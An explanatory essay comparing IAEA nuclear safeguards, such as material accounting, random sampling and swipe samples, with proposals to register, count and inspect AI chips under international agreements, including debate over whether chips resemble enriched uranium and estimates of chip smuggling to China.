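# AI chips compared with fissile material, and what inspectors of AI could not detect

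## How inspectors find and count nuclear material

Proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) often take nuclear arms control as their model. All but ten of the world's states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors check that promise mainly by tracking scarce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Many of the AI proposals would have inspectors track advanced computer chips instead, since developers need thousands of them to build the most capable systems. How far the comparison holds depends on what inspectors can measure in each case and how small a violation they could detect.

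The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body within the United Nations system, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and fuel plants to weapons. It does this through accounting, inspection and sampling, which are together called safeguards.

### Why the material is the hard part

Mined uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which are isotopes, or atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. A uranium bomb needs a high proportion of uranium-235. Because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, producers have to separate them by their slight difference in mass. Most enrichment plants do this by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which raises the share of uranium-235 a little. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Uranium counts as highly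 enriched at 20% or above, and weapon designers prefer around 90%.

Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium chemically.

A state can design, build and test the rest of a bomb before it has any fissile material, and the IAEA plans as if it has done so. The 2022 edition of the agency's *Safeguards Glossary* gives estimates of how long the state would then need to turn various materials into finished metal parts. The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, which is the approximate amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The detection goals in the last column below, which govern how often inspectors visit, come from the glossary's 2001 edition.

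| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

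For metal, the one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so inspectors could meet it and still arrive too late. Critics also dispute the quantities. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* includes a proposal from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would put plutonium at 1 kg.

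### The material balance

The core of safeguards is bookkeeping. For each plant, or part of a plant, the operator records what was there at the start of a period, what came in and what went out. At the end, staff measure what is left, and inspectors check those measurements with their own. The difference between the books and the stock is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

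An imaginary plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg, so its books show 120 kg. If the year-end measurement finds 117 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

The significance of that 3 kg depends on the form of the material. If the material comes in whole pieces, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference between the records and the measured stock should be exactly zero, and any other result points to a mistake or theft. If it flows as liquid, powder or gas, every measurement carries some error and a non-zero difference is normal. Suppose the combined error at the imaginary plant has a standard deviation of 2 kg. The missing 3 kg is then one and a half standard deviations, below the IAEA's usual threshold of two or three, so the agency would have no statistical ground for suspicion. If the standard deviation were half a kilogram, the same 3 kg would be six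 standard deviations and a serious matter. A state that wants to steal from such a plant can therefore take a little at a time, without falsifying the records, and hope that measurement error hides the loss.

Alternatively it can falsify the books, in which case only an inspector's own measurement will expose the gap. Inspectors cannot open everything, so they pick containers at random. The IAEA works out how many with the formula

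n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, D is the number a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity, and β is the accepted risk of missing the theft. With 100 containers of 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief must empty four to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of opening at least one of the four, inspectors have to check 44. The thief's best reply is to skim 80 grams from every container instead. Any container the inspectors pick will then be short, but only by 4%, and a crude instrument that merely confirms the presence of plutonium would miss it. For this reason inspectors check many containers with quick methods and a few with very precise ones.

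### Seals, cameras and swipe samples

Measuring nuclear material is slow, so inspectors seal containers and doors to keep their results valid after they leave. One type of seal has a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening of a fibre-optic loop. Simpler seals carry a unique number and unique markings, and inspectors examine them for damage. Cameras watch storage halls and transfer routes, and radiation detectors at doorways register material passing through. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors measure the material again to determine whether any was taken.

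Inspectors use swipe sampling to look for work that a state has not declared. They wipe a wall, pipe or machine with ultraclean cotton and send the cloth to a laboratory. Analysts there can pick out individual particles about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, hit each with a beam of ions and determine its isotopes from the fragments that fly off. A ball of uranium oxide that size weighs about six trillionths of a gram, roughly four million billion times less than the 25 kg that inspectors worry about.

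A particle of that size is informative because its isotopes depend on its history. Uranium at 60% enrichment does not occur in nature, so inspectors who find a speck of it in a plant that supposedly makes 5% reactor fuel will ask for an explanation. Uranium-236 forms in reactors, so more than a very faint trace of it shows that some of the uranium has been in one. One plutonium isotope decays into the element americium with a half-life of about 14 years, which lets analysts estimate when someone last purified the sample.

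Inspectors also rely on two physical facts about nuclear material. First, uranium and plutonium do not appear from nowhere or vanish, apart from calculable losses to radioactive decay and reactor use, so any imbalance in the accounts has a real cause. Second, both emit radiation. Neutrons and gamma rays pass through the walls of a closed can, and instruments can use them to identify the isotopes inside and estimate their mass. Plutonium also gives off measurable heat.

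Swipe samples show which materials people handled at a site but give little idea of the amount, and inspectors must be allowed into the site to take them. The agreement that governs sampling across whole regions bars the IAEA from seeking access for such sampling until its governing board has approved the method.

Finding secret sites is a separate problem, and enrichment plants are especially hard to spot from outside. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how nuclear verification has performed. Under the older safeguards, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, although every weapons programme that inspectors missed either came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. After Iraq, governments gave inspectors wider rights, and inspectors now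 rely heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to choose suspect sites. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the record contains only a few known attempts at serious violation and would not include any that went undetected.

### What 1% means at a large plant

The material balance is hardest to establish at reprocessing plants, because the plutonium flows in solution through a complex network of pipes and tanks behind thick shielding. Ehinger and Johnson (2009), in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, called the plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan the largest challenge the IAEA had faced. It is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building an irresistible terrorist target, experts say*.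 The plant is still unfinished, and *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (nuclear-news, 2026, reprinted from the Japan Times) describes repeated postponements.

The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* on nuclear trade with Japan puts the uncertainty in measuring plutonium in process at plus or minus 1% at best. For a plant with a yearly flow of 8 tonnes, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the 1% is one standard deviation and the alarm is set at two standard deviations, a thief who took 160 kg over the year, enough for twenty bombs by the IAEA's measure, would have a 50% chance of setting it off. To detect the loss of one significant quantity 90% of the time, the plant would have to reduce its standard deviation to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the yearly flow.

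More frequent balances help somewhat. The plant would process about 670 kg in a month, and a standard deviation of 1% of that is under 7 kg, so a sudden theft of 8 kg would still be only slightly more than one standard deviation. The errors in twelve monthly balances also don't simply average out, because a badly calibrated tank reads wrong in the same direction every month.

Japan's smaller plant at Tokai shows how such errors add up. Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the initial estimate of what the spent fuel contained. The gap was about 3%, or some 25 significant quantities. A Japanese official attributed most of it to measurement shortcomings and miscalculation, though the figures alone could not rule out theft. The official's explanation is plausible, because the estimates of plutonium in arriving fuel came from reactor calculations,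 and Ehinger and Johnson describe biases in those estimates that varied by reactor type.

Real accounts can also balance to well within 1%. Rokkasho has run in tests, and its plutonium account for 2007, published by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, opens with 737 kg, adds 1,880 kg separated during the year and closes at 2,612 kg. That is about 5 kg below the sum, and the account divides the difference among waste, discards and material unaccounted for. One year's close balance is weak evidence that the errors were small, because errors of opposite sign can cancel.

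The IAEA therefore does not rely on the balance alone at such plants. At Rokkasho, its staff identified nearly 100 tanks that mattered for safeguards and took part in calibrating them, watching three complete calibration runs for the most important ones. During one test, air bubbles collected under metal sheaths in the tank used to measure incoming dissolved fuel and distorted the pressure readings used to calculate its volume. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost. Monitoring tank levels and flows may reveal an unexplained transfer even when the yearly balance is too uncertain to show that plutonium is missing.

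### The uranium the IAEA can no longer locate

All these methods need access, which the IAEA has lost in Iran. The agency's last estimate of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The estimate dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel began a bombing campaign that the United States later joined. As EconoTimes reported in *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency told its members in September 2026 that it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location.

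In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, still expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, according to Pandey (2026), in *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. They had not resumed at any of the bombed sites by mid-November, when Reuters (2026), in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, described the agency's latest confidential report. That report covers both the stockpile and an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

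The agency aims to detect a diversion of unused highly enriched uranium within a month, and almost eighteen months have now passed. The instruments still work, so if inspectors regain access, they can weigh and analyse whatever they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, since some of the uranium may be under rubble and some may have been removed by truck.

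### What there would be to count in AI

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a mathematical formula whose behaviour depends on its weights, a file of billions of numbers. Developers produce the weights in a training run. They start with random numbers, feed the model a piece of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of words, then train the model further on tasks and conversations. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it does not change the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with suitable chips and ordinary software.

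Both activities consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and "compute" means the amount of calculation used or available. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

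AI chips are processors built for this arithmetic. A common yardstick is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia, which can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but in practice reaches perhaps 40% of that during training. At this rate the example would take one chip 500 years, or 6,000 chips a month. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert mixed collections into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same computing power. Developers install thousands of chips in data centres and link them with fast cables so they can work together on one model. The resulting weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

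Most proposed rules on AI development would apply to training runs. Baker gives the example of an agreement requiring an independent auditor to approve in advance any run with high-risk characteristics, such as compute above a set threshold. To enforce such a rule, inspectors would first have to know where the AI chips are, including any that a state has not declared. Proposals for chip registries address this part. Inspectors would then have to establish how many FLOP the declared chips carried out over a period, and whether those were for training or inference, which use the same chips. A developer could also split one large run into several that each stay under the threshold, perhaps in different buildings, so inspectors would need a way to tell which calculations contributed to the same model.

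Baker notes that the threshold would need revision because better methods lower the compute that a dangerous model requires. Inspectors would also have to avoid exposing industrial or state secrets, or states would not let them in.

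## The argument that chips play the part of enriched uranium

Developing an advanced AI model requires data, algorithms, skilled staff and compute. Data and algorithms are files, which people can easily copy and send anywhere. Compute comes from AI chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, install and power. This is why supporters of international limits on AI often compare chips to uranium.

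Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the comparison in detail in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that compute is the easiest of AI's ingredients to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they take thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning whoever controls them can keep others from using them. Compute can be counted in FLOP, and very few companies carry out the hardest steps in making the chips.

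### From ore to model

Sastry and colleagues compare the production of an AI model to the production of enriched uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore, which mills concentrate into yellowcake, a powder of uranium oxides. Enrichment plants then process it for reactors or weapons. Similarly, fabs turn silicon and other materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may fall below or above some level of capability. Both stages of each process are slow, difficult and expensive, and both products have safe and harmful uses.

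Governments and the IAEA track uranium from the mine onwards. They license exports, inspect plants, and record who holds material and where it goes. Sastry and colleagues suggested similar records for chips, from the fab to the data centre, backed by inspections and satellite images. They observed that no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon and that few states have acquired one, and they attributed this partly to nuclear controls. It is hard to say how much the controls contributed, since alliances and fear of retaliation also kept states from building bombs.

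This version compares the chip to yellowcake and the trained model to enriched uranium. Nobody can make a uranium bomb from yellowcake without enriching it first. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) instead compared the chip to enriched uranium, writing that the goal should be to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". This is a stronger claim, because a state with highly enriched uranium may be only days or weeks from finished bomb parts. A state with a warehouse of new chips still has to install them, gather data and train a model for months, unless it has obtained the weights of a finished one.

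### The chip as a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues corrected their comparison in a footnote. Training turns data into weights, and the chip is the machine that does this. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge than like the uranium inside it, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant.

| Nuclear chain | Chip as material | Chip as machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake | AI chips | Training data |
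| Centrifuge | No counterpart | AI chip |
| Enrichment plant | No counterpart | Data centre |
| Enriched uranium | Trained model | Trained model |

The correction matters to inspectors because a machine's output depends on how long it runs. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units if the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. If each centrifuge does one unit a year, slightly more than Iran's first model does, 5,400 machines need a year and 21,600 need three months. Analysts call the time needed the breakout time.

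The same division works for AI. One H100 would take about 500 years to train the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, so 500 chips could train it in a year and 2,000 in three months. Inspectors who count a state's chips can calculate an upper limit on what it could have trained, much as they can count centrifuges to calculate the most uranium it could have enriched.

Inspectors cannot learn what machines did by counting them. At an enrichment plant they can work this out from the uranium, because the uranium-235 in the product and the waste has to add up to what came in. Data are not conserved in this way, since a developer can copy, use and delete them. If chips play the part of centrifuges, inspectors could therefore draw up a material balance only for the chips, and not for anything that flows through the AI chain.

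Nuclear inspectors have some experience of counting machines. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the Natanz plant to 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium and let the IAEA monitor the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes. Iran ended that monitoring in 2021, and the agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made. A chip registry could fail in the same way, because inspectors cannot tell from the chips they can still see how many others a factory made while it was unmonitored.

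Controls on the sale of nuclear equipment also have a mixed record. *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes how governments before 1991 concentrated on reactors, centrifuges and fissile material. They paid little attention to dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses, and Iraq imported them to build a fairly sophisticated weapons programme. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their nuclear exports, now also lists such goods. They include machine tools and lasers, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

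### How few companies make the parts

Chips may be easier to control than the goods on that list. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2019 count by Doyle, who found between 6 and 59 manufacturers of each dual-use good. Some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

Chip production is most concentrated at lithography, the step in which a machine projects a circuit's pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. ASML (2026) reported sales of 300 new lithography systems in 2025, including simpler kinds, down from 380 the year before. Its revenue still rose, and heise online's *Lithography systems* noted that it had sold more of the complex EUV models. The article named TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron among the buyers. Tracking every new EUV machine to its destination would mean tracing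 fewer than 300 deliveries a year.

The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic in an AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names Samsung and Intel as TSMC's only competitors in the most advanced generations as of 2023. According to *Jensen Huang*, Patel's April 2026 podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with numbers fast enough to avoid leaving it idle. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor in one package. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, though Google and Amazon also have their own.

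These suppliers are struggling to meet demand. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that chip production was becoming the tightest limit on the compute AI companies could obtain. The usual limit in the previous two years had been power for data centres. Patel quoted an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI would take 60% of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

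Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Patel that no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts longer than two or three years. One of his examples was packaging, where two years of heavy investment had relieved a shortage. But most of his examples are of existing suppliers adding capacity, which can end a shortage without any new company or country learning to make the product. Inspectors care more about how many makers there are than about how long buyers wait.

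The number of makers shows how many sellers governments would have to supervise. It is only a partial measure, because a determined state might still build a worse version of the same product for its own use, at a price no commercial buyer would pay.

### Who compares chips to uranium

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found frequent discussion of the IAEA as a model. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also cited the agency as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent for AI.

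An "IAEA for AI" could set standards or test models without counting chips, so calling for one does not require accepting the uranium comparison. Other plans do depend on the comparison. Ansari describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, for an international AI agency alongside a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cullen O'Keefe, another co-author, proposed "Chips for Peace". In Hatz's summary, participating states would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that do not join.

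Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, for instance by showing which nuclear methods would fail. Designing inspections requires a closer match between the technologies, because a method that relies on radiation will not work on a chip, however similar the politics may be.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, has the most detailed plan for handling chips like uranium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under the plan, sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Officials would visit data centres, and cameras built to reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there. Owners would have to scrap obsolete chips under supervision so that they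 could not secretly resell them.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and the models' scores on standard tests. Even with a correlation that high across models of very different sizes, two models trained with the same compute could still score very differently.

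They aim to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. To restrain the great powers, they rely on the threat that rivals would sabotage a dangerous project. Inspectors would have to notice when a small number of chips go missing to keep them from a terrorist group, but under an agreement between the United States and China they would mainly have to rule out large hidden programmes.

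Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, uses a nuclear comparison to oppose chip sales to China altogether. In January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, he said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The rest of the remark, reported in eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026), was about bragging that Boeing had made the casings. In an essay the same month, he again called for an end to chip sales to China, Quartz reported.

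Amodei's remark compares the chip to a finished weapon, which goes further than Hendrycks and colleagues do. It is also an argument for denying China chips, whereas under an inspection agreement China would have AI chips and be asked to account for them. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain if they stayed short of chips, although Amodei was also criticising Nvidia, one of Anthropic's major investors. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that stake and his view that the United States is "many years ahead" in chipmaking.

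### Whether anyone can be excluded

Kahn and Horowitz reject the whole approach in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can obtain without them. In their view, plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, and AI has no equivalent. Compute comes closest, but reports describe large-scale smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips to China. Kahn and Horowitz expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and better algorithms to reduce the need for the best chips. Export controls would then delay the spread of AI but not stop it.

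Enriched uranium, like an advanced chip, is scarce mainly because it is hard to make. Part of this objection is therefore mistaken. Kahn and Horowitz call plutonium and enriched uranium specialised minerals that are not widely available, but neither is mined. Uranium ore is fairly common. The scarcity comes from enrichment and reprocessing, which are industrial processes that a state can learn, and Pakistan, North Korea and Iran all built centrifuge plants.

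A stronger objection is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, while a bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945. Supporters of chip controls largely accept this. Sastry and colleagues wrote that such controls may affect when others gain a capability more than whether they do. Ansari warns that controls built into chips depend on manufacturing staying concentrated. He cites an estimate that the necessary devices would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Manufacturing may no longer be concentrated by then.

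The evidence on smuggling is less clear. Belfield, whom Ansari quotes, says most assessments find the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant", which conflicts with the reports that Kahn and Horowitz rely on. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement without a reliable record of where chips are, and current export controls do little to track a chip after the seller ships it. Smuggling shows that people can evade these controls, but it is weak evidence about how well a registry with inspections would work, which no government has tried on this scale.

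Kahn and Horowitz also argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. Patel conceded much the same while defending the uranium comparison to Huang, saying that there is no critical amount of compute and that any extra amount helps. This makes it harder to set a target for inspectors. The IAEA can plan around 25 kg of uranium-235 because a much smaller amount would not make a bomb, though critics dispute the exact figure. Chips have no such physical threshold, so negotiators would have to decide how large a hidden stock they were willing to miss.

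### Two uses or thousands

Enriched uranium is used mainly in reactors and bombs, while AI chips serve banks, hospitals, film studios, weather forecasters and many others. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that both technologies need finite physical inputs, but they see "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and they write that neither process has a peaceful purpose. They find no such line in AI, where a system that helps scientists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

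Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes that the lines are hard in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* She observes that most nuclear proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where the line was. In her account, states settled it by political, legal and technical negotiation. Japan's Rokkasho plant supports her point, since it is meant to separate plutonium by the tonne for power stations. Highly enriched uranium also fuels some submarines and research reactors.

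Röhrlich's reply removes the supposed contrast in principle, but a practical one remains. Once negotiators have set a limit on enrichment, a laboratory can tell from a single speck whether a plant has exceeded it. An agreement on AI could set its limit in FLOP, and the number would be no more arbitrary than the 20% at which uranium counts as highly enriched. But an H100 used in training a forbidden model looks the same as one used all year to answer customers' questions, so an inspector who finds one in a data centre learns almost nothing about its purpose.

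The range of uses also makes controls more burdensome, because most owners of AI chips use them for ordinary commercial purposes and would face registration and inspections too. Sastry and colleagues would limit the burden by covering only high-end data-centre chips in industrial quantities, leaving out small clusters and ordinary computers.

Inspectors might have far fewer chip owners to deal with than the number of AI developers suggests. Klyman and Piliero see a decentralised industry, in which companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. But many developers rent chips from large cloud companies, and according to Patel, five of these companies account for 60% of Nvidia's revenue.

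### Huang's objection

Patel put the uranium comparison to Huang in an argument over chip sales to China. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy", and later said of Nvidia's product and China that "it's a chip that they can make themselves". He pointed to Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, which had just had a record year and, by his account, had shipped millions of chips. He added that China has abundant electricity, so its developers can make up for weaker chips by running more of them. He said one might as well apply the argument to ordinary memory chips or to electricity.

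Huang has an obvious commercial interest because Nvidia, as he told Patel, no longer has the very large share of the Chinese market it once had. He may still be right about Chinese manufacturing, but the interview also contains evidence against him. Patel said that Huawei's 910C chip reaches between a third and a half of the H200's performance, and that founders of Chinese AI companies describe compute as their main constraint. Huang agreed that Nvidia's chips are better. He also said that the United States has a hundred times more compute than anywhere else, but that China already has enough for the cyberattacks that worried Patel. Both statements can be true if the attacks need relatively little compute, in which case withholding chips would do little to prevent them.

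China's ability to make its own chips weakens the case for denying it foreign ones, but it doesn't distinguish chips from uranium, because states can also enrich uranium themselves. That is why the IAEA inspects domestic enrichment plants. If China bought all its AI chips abroad, inspectors could check their count against the sellers' independent records. For chips made in China, inspectors would have to start counting inside the fabs, and the Chinese government would have to let them in.

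### Five separate claims

The comparison contains at least five claims, some of which could be true while others are false, but people on both sides tend to argue about it as a whole.

The best-supported claim is that chips are scarce. At the most advanced level, one company sells the key machines and three make the memory. But the evidence covers only a few years and applies less well to the older generations of chips that China already makes.

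A second claim is that chips are necessary for advanced AI, as fissile material is for nuclear weapons. Nobody can train or run an advanced model without processors of some kind, but the number of chips a developer needs depends on its algorithms and on whether it starts from someone else's weights.

Chips would also have to be traceable. Uranium emits radiation and has telltale isotopes, but a chip has only the serial number its maker gives it, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that chips are harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to make up for some of this because they believe undeclared data centres would be easy to see from above.

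For chips to play the part of enriched uranium, a count of them would have to measure what an agreement restricts. Chips come in whole pieces, so an inventory of them should balance exactly, which a reprocessing plant's inventory cannot. But an agreement would mostly restrict computation, which depends on how long the chips ran and what they were doing.

Finally, the comparison requires that chips be hard to make in secret. Doyle's count of manufacturers has little bearing on this, because a government hiding a fab would not be competing for customers and could accept slow production and high costs. If such a fab went undetected, even a perfect count of declared chips would not include its output.

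## Counting chips that emit nothing

An AI chip consists mostly of silicon and copper, with small amounts of other metals, as do the chips in laptops and games consoles. It gives off no radiation or heat while switched off, so detectors at a border cannot pick it up. A customs officer who X-rays a crate of chips will see circuit boards, but a board with a restricted chip looks much like one with a permitted chip.

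Swipe samples would not help either, because the dust in a data centre is the same whatever the chips calculated. The chips keep no lasting record, because their working memory goes blank soon after they lose power. The logs of past jobs are ordinary files that the owner can delete or alter. Transistors slow down very slightly with use, so a laboratory might be able to distinguish a worn chip from a new one, but it could not determine what the worn chip had calculated.

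Chips emit no radiation, but some nuclear material is also hard to detect at a border. In 1990 Steve Fetter and other American and Soviet physicists calculated that portable detectors could pick up an unshielded warhead from tens of metres away if it contained kilograms of plutonium or uranium-238. Highly enriched uranium alone is much harder to find. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium emits only one or two neutrons a second, compared with about 60,000 for the same amount of weapons-grade plutonium.

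Twenty-five kilograms of such uranium might emit 40 neutrons a second in all directions. A perfect one-square-metre detector a metre away would catch about three of them a second, on top of a natural background of roughly 100 a second. After a minute the excess would be about two and a half standard deviations, which is barely enough for an alarm. The uranium also emits gamma rays, but half a millimetre of lead stops half of those at the main energy, and a centimetre stops all but about one in a million. Well-shielded uranium can therefore be detected from about a metre away.

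Once inspectors open a container of uranium, a laboratory can identify the material from a speck, but to identify chips in an open crate, they still depend on information that somebody has attached to the chips.

### Serial numbers and registries

Proposals to replace the missing signature use four kinds of information.

| Method | What inspectors read | What a match proves | What it assumes about the owner |
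|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number | The number on the chip or its board | Something with that number was there that day | Has not moved the number to another device |
| Registry | Records of each sale and move | Somebody reported that owner and place | Reports every transfer truthfully |
| Built-in identity | The chip's signed reply to a random number | A device with the chip's secret key replied | Cannot extract the key |
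| Delay check | The time the signed reply takes | That device was within a certain distance | Cannot extract the key, and keeps the chip online |

Manufacturers already give advanced chips unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk. The article proposed a registry that would list each chip's owner, be updated with every sale, and cover damaged and retired chips. Its precedents include registries of cars and fissile material. The comparison with cars is slightly optimistic, because police can read number plates on the road, while chips are used indoors.

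*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a stricter version. Inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers out of the system, and any fab that inspectors could not track would stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient today because so few companies make the essential parts. They leave aside whether governments and companies would accept it.

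Counting declared chips would be easier than measuring plutonium. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 registered chips and the owner has removed 1,000. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors who ask to see 230 chips, chosen at random by serial number, have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 are gone, they need to check about 2,300 for the same chance. The owner cannot take 4% of every chip, as a thief could take 4% of the plutonium from every container. But the owner could replace a missing chip with a weaker or broken device, so inspectors would have to switch on some of the chips and test them.

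A chip count would be valid only for the day of the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes that inspectors install cameras after the count to confirm that chips stay in place. This needs no new technology and could begin immediately, but states would have to let inspectors into their data centres.

### How paper tracing has failed

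American export controls rely mainly on paperwork about buyers and destinations. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that it was "nearly impossible" for a chip company to know its end users (Gioino, 2026, *‘You don’t make Uncrustables’*). Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers and then sell the servers on.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many chips have reached China illegally. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's. This may partly explain why Belfield disagrees with Kahn and Horowitz about how much smuggling matters.

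Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first method added up indictments and press reports about chips leaving legal channels, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling was detected, with 25% as the middle value, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each might handle, and gave about 700,000.

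Two earlier estimates are of the same order of magnitude as Epoch AI's. CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But the ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS one, and Epoch AI also took much of its grey-market method from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

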